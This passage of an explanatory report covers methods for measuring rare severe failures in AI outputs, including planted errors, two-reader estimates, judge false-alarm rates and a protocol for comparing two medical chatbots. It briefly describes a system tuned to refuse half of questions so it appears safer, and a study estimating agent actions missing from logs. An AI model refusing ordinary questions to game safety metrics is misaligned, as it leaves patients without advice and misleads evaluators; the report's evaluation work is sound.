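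Raters can lower their score for an output with a planted error without highlighting the error. Kocmi and colleagues replaced parts of some translations with random words. Raters scored the damaged version lower than the original 86% of the time, but highlighted the damage in only 56% of cases. Counting only the highlights would have underestimated how often raters noticed something wrong.

The number of planted failures also affects what share of them a rater finds. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), Llama-3.3-70B found 94% of security flaws when each program file contained one, but only 46% when each contained nine. People may instead find a larger share when failures are more common. A detection rate applies to samples with a similar number of failures, so a rater who finds 90% of them in an enriched sample may find far fewer in everyday work, where failures are rarer.

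Planted failures measure recall, the share of failures that a rater or judge finds, but not precision, the share of its flags that are correct. *To Err Is Human* (2025) tested the two separately. It measured its checker's recall on 90 mistakes planted in copies of AI papers, and its precision by reviewing the checker's flags on 60 published papers by hand. A small test gives only a rough estimate of recall. If a judge finds 47 of 50 planted failures, its measured recall is 94%, but its true recall could be anywhere from about 83% to 99%.

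### Using two independent readers

Two readers can reveal how many failures both of them missed, without any planting. Klazar (2025), in *Cardinalities in proofreading*, traces the method to the mathematician George Pólya, who described it in 1975 for misprints. If one reader finds a errors, another finds b, and c are common to both, the total is about

ab / c

Suppose one pharmacist finds 12 severe failures, another finds 10, and eight are the same. The second pharmacist found two thirds of the first one's failures. If the second pharmacist also found two thirds of all the severe failures, there are 15 in total. Together they found 12 + 10 − 8 = 14 different failures, so they probably missed one. A version of this estimate that corrects for small numbers, (a + 1)(b + 1) / (c + 1) − 1, gives a total of 14.9, where a and b are the numbers each pharmacist found and c is the number both found.

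The formula assumes that every failure is equally easy to find. Tierney (1983), in *The hazards of optimal proofreading*, warned that conclusions from proofreading models can be extremely misleading when this is false. Suppose there are 20 failures, ten obvious and ten subtle, and each pharmacist has a 90% chance of finding each obvious one and a 10% chance of finding each subtle one. On average, each pharmacist finds ten failures, and both find about 8.2 of the same ones. The formula then gives a total of 12.2, so the pharmacists appear to have missed fewer than one failure when they have missed about eight.

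False alarms that appear on only one list cause the opposite error, making the estimate too high. *"Not Used Elsewhere" Is Not "Unused" in a Lean Formalization* (2026), a study of a computer-checked proof, points out that if one list is complete and half the entries on the other are wrong, the estimate is twice the true total. An expert should therefore remove false alarms before anyone applies the formula.

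Theodoro (2026), in *Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded*, shows that the approach can work well but can also fail without warning. The study estimated how many of an agent's actions were missing from every record of its work. In a live test with logging software that lost data, the 95% range contained the true number in 269 of 277 usable runs. In a simulation, the logs lost a fifth more of the actions that left no visible trace at the end. The range was then barely wider than before, but it contained the true number only 18.7% of the time.

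The live estimate worked because Theodoro used a different kind of source, the final state of the system, alongside two sets of logs. With the logs alone, the range contained the true number in only 10 of the 277 runs. Similarly, one pharmacist could read the chatbot's answers while another checks the recommended doses against a reference database. Litvak found a gain from pooling different AI reviewers, but not from running the same reviewer three times. A new search can also find what an earlier one missed, as happened with the incident that Anthropic overlooked in its first review of its transcripts.

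### Stable ratings and needless refusals

A severity rating is of little use if the same rater would give a different one next month. Kocmi and colleagues had raters repeat their work after two months. The two sets of scores had a correlation of 0.40 with their method and 0.19 with an older method that also classifies errors. Raters using the older method marked overlapping errors only 29% of the time and gave the same severity only 17% of the time. These were mostly small faults in short passages. Fatal doses should be easier to rate consistently, but an evaluator should test this.

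Different groups of raters can also disagree about the number of errors. With the older method, one group marked 3.37 errors per passage and another marked 0.53 in the same translations, although both groups called about a third of the errors they marked major. If a different group had rated each system, one system could have appeared to make about six times as many errors as an identical one. The same people should therefore rate both systems, without knowing which system produced each answer.

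Evaluators also need to count refusals, or a system can appear safer by answering less. Suppose System B's developer makes it refuse half of all questions, and fatal answers fall from ten to five per 10,000 questions. One in 1,000 of its answers is still fatal, and half of the patients now get no advice. A report should give severe failures per 10,000 questions, severe failures per 10,000 answers, and the share of reasonable questions that the system refused. A refusal that could itself cause severe harm, such as refusing to say what to do after an overdose, should count as a severe failure.

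### When most flags are false

Even a good judge raises mostly false alarms when failures are rare enough. Suppose one output in 10,000 is a severe failure, and a judge flags 94% of failures and 1% of harmless outputs. Among a million outputs:

- 100 are failures, and the judge flags 94 of them.
- 999,900 are harmless, and the judge flags 9,999 of them.

That is about 106 false flags for every true one. The judge is still useful for choosing which outputs people should read, because it cuts a million to about 10,100 and misses only six failures.

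For at least half of its flags to be correct, the judge could flag no more than about one in 10,600 harmless outputs. By the rule of three, showing that would take about 32,000 harmless outputs without a false alarm. Mohammadi's best judge raised no false alarms in 100 clean runs, which is compatible with a false-alarm rate as high as 3.6%. If 5% of runs had faults, anywhere from about 55% to all of its flags could be correct.

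### A complete protocol for Systems A and B

The hospital could combine these methods as follows. The example assumes a judge model with the same 94% recall and 1% false-alarm rate, and two pharmacists who each recognise about 90% of fatal answers.

1. **Set the severity.** Thirty pharmacists and patients each make 20 choices between gambles. Suppose they settle on −1,000 for a fatal answer. The hospital agrees in advance to choose the system with the higher mean on this uncapped scale, and to publish the number of severe failures beside it.

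2. **Collect answers.** The hospital takes 20,000 real questions and sends them to both systems. B gives about 20 fatal answers and A gives none.

3. **Plant failures.** A pharmacist who takes no further part makes 100 copies of good answers and turns each into a fatal one.

4. **Screen.** The judge reads everything. It flags about 19 of B's fatal answers, 94 of the planted ones and 400 harmless ones, or 513 in all.

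5. **Add ordinary answers.** The hospital draws 500 unflagged answers from each system at random. Each of these counts about 40 times in the averages and each flagged answer counts once, while the planted answers don't count at all.

6. **Rate.** Both pharmacists read all 1,513 answers in random order, without knowing which system wrote them or whether the judge flagged them. They mark severe failures and needless refusals, then score helpfulness. A third pharmacist settles disagreements, which might take another 100 ratings.

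7. **Repeat.** A month later, the two pharmacists rate 150 of the answers again.

About 7% of the answers the pharmacists read are fatal, compared with 0.1% of B's output, which should make the failures easier to notice. Suppose each pharmacist finds 17 of B's fatal answers, and 15 of those are found by both. Together they have found 19, and the two-reader formula also gives a total of about 19. Dividing by the judge's 94% recall on the planted failures gives about 20 in 20,000, which is the true number. The hospital could then report "10 in 10,000, like this one" for B and "none found in 20,000, so probably fewer than 2 in 10,000" for A.

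If a fatal answer scores −1,000, B's mean is about 6.2 and A's is 7.0. Allowing for chance does not change the ranking, since A would still lead by about 6.8 to 6.6 if B's true rate of fatal answers were as low as 6 in 10,000 and A's as high as 1.6 in 10,000.

| Part of the protocol | Human ratings or choices |
|---|---|
| Gambles | 600 |
| Two pharmacists reading 1,513 answers each | 3,026 |
| Settling disagreements | about 100 |
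| Repeat ratings | 300 |
| Total | about 4,000 |

At a minute per rating, this takes about 67 hours. If both pharmacists read all 40,000 answers instead, their 80,000 ratings would take more than 1,300 hours.

The reduction in ratings depends on the judge. If A has a kind of fatal failure that the judge never flags and nobody thought to plant, only the 500 unflagged answers could reveal it, and finding none there shows only that its rate is probably below 0.6%. On the agreed scale, a hidden rate of one in 5,000 would lower A's score by 0.2 points. Ruling that out by reading would take 15,000 unflagged answers from each system, or 60,000 ratings. A second judge from a different developer would add only about 800 ratings, for roughly 400 false flags, and could catch some of the failures that the first judge can't recognise.
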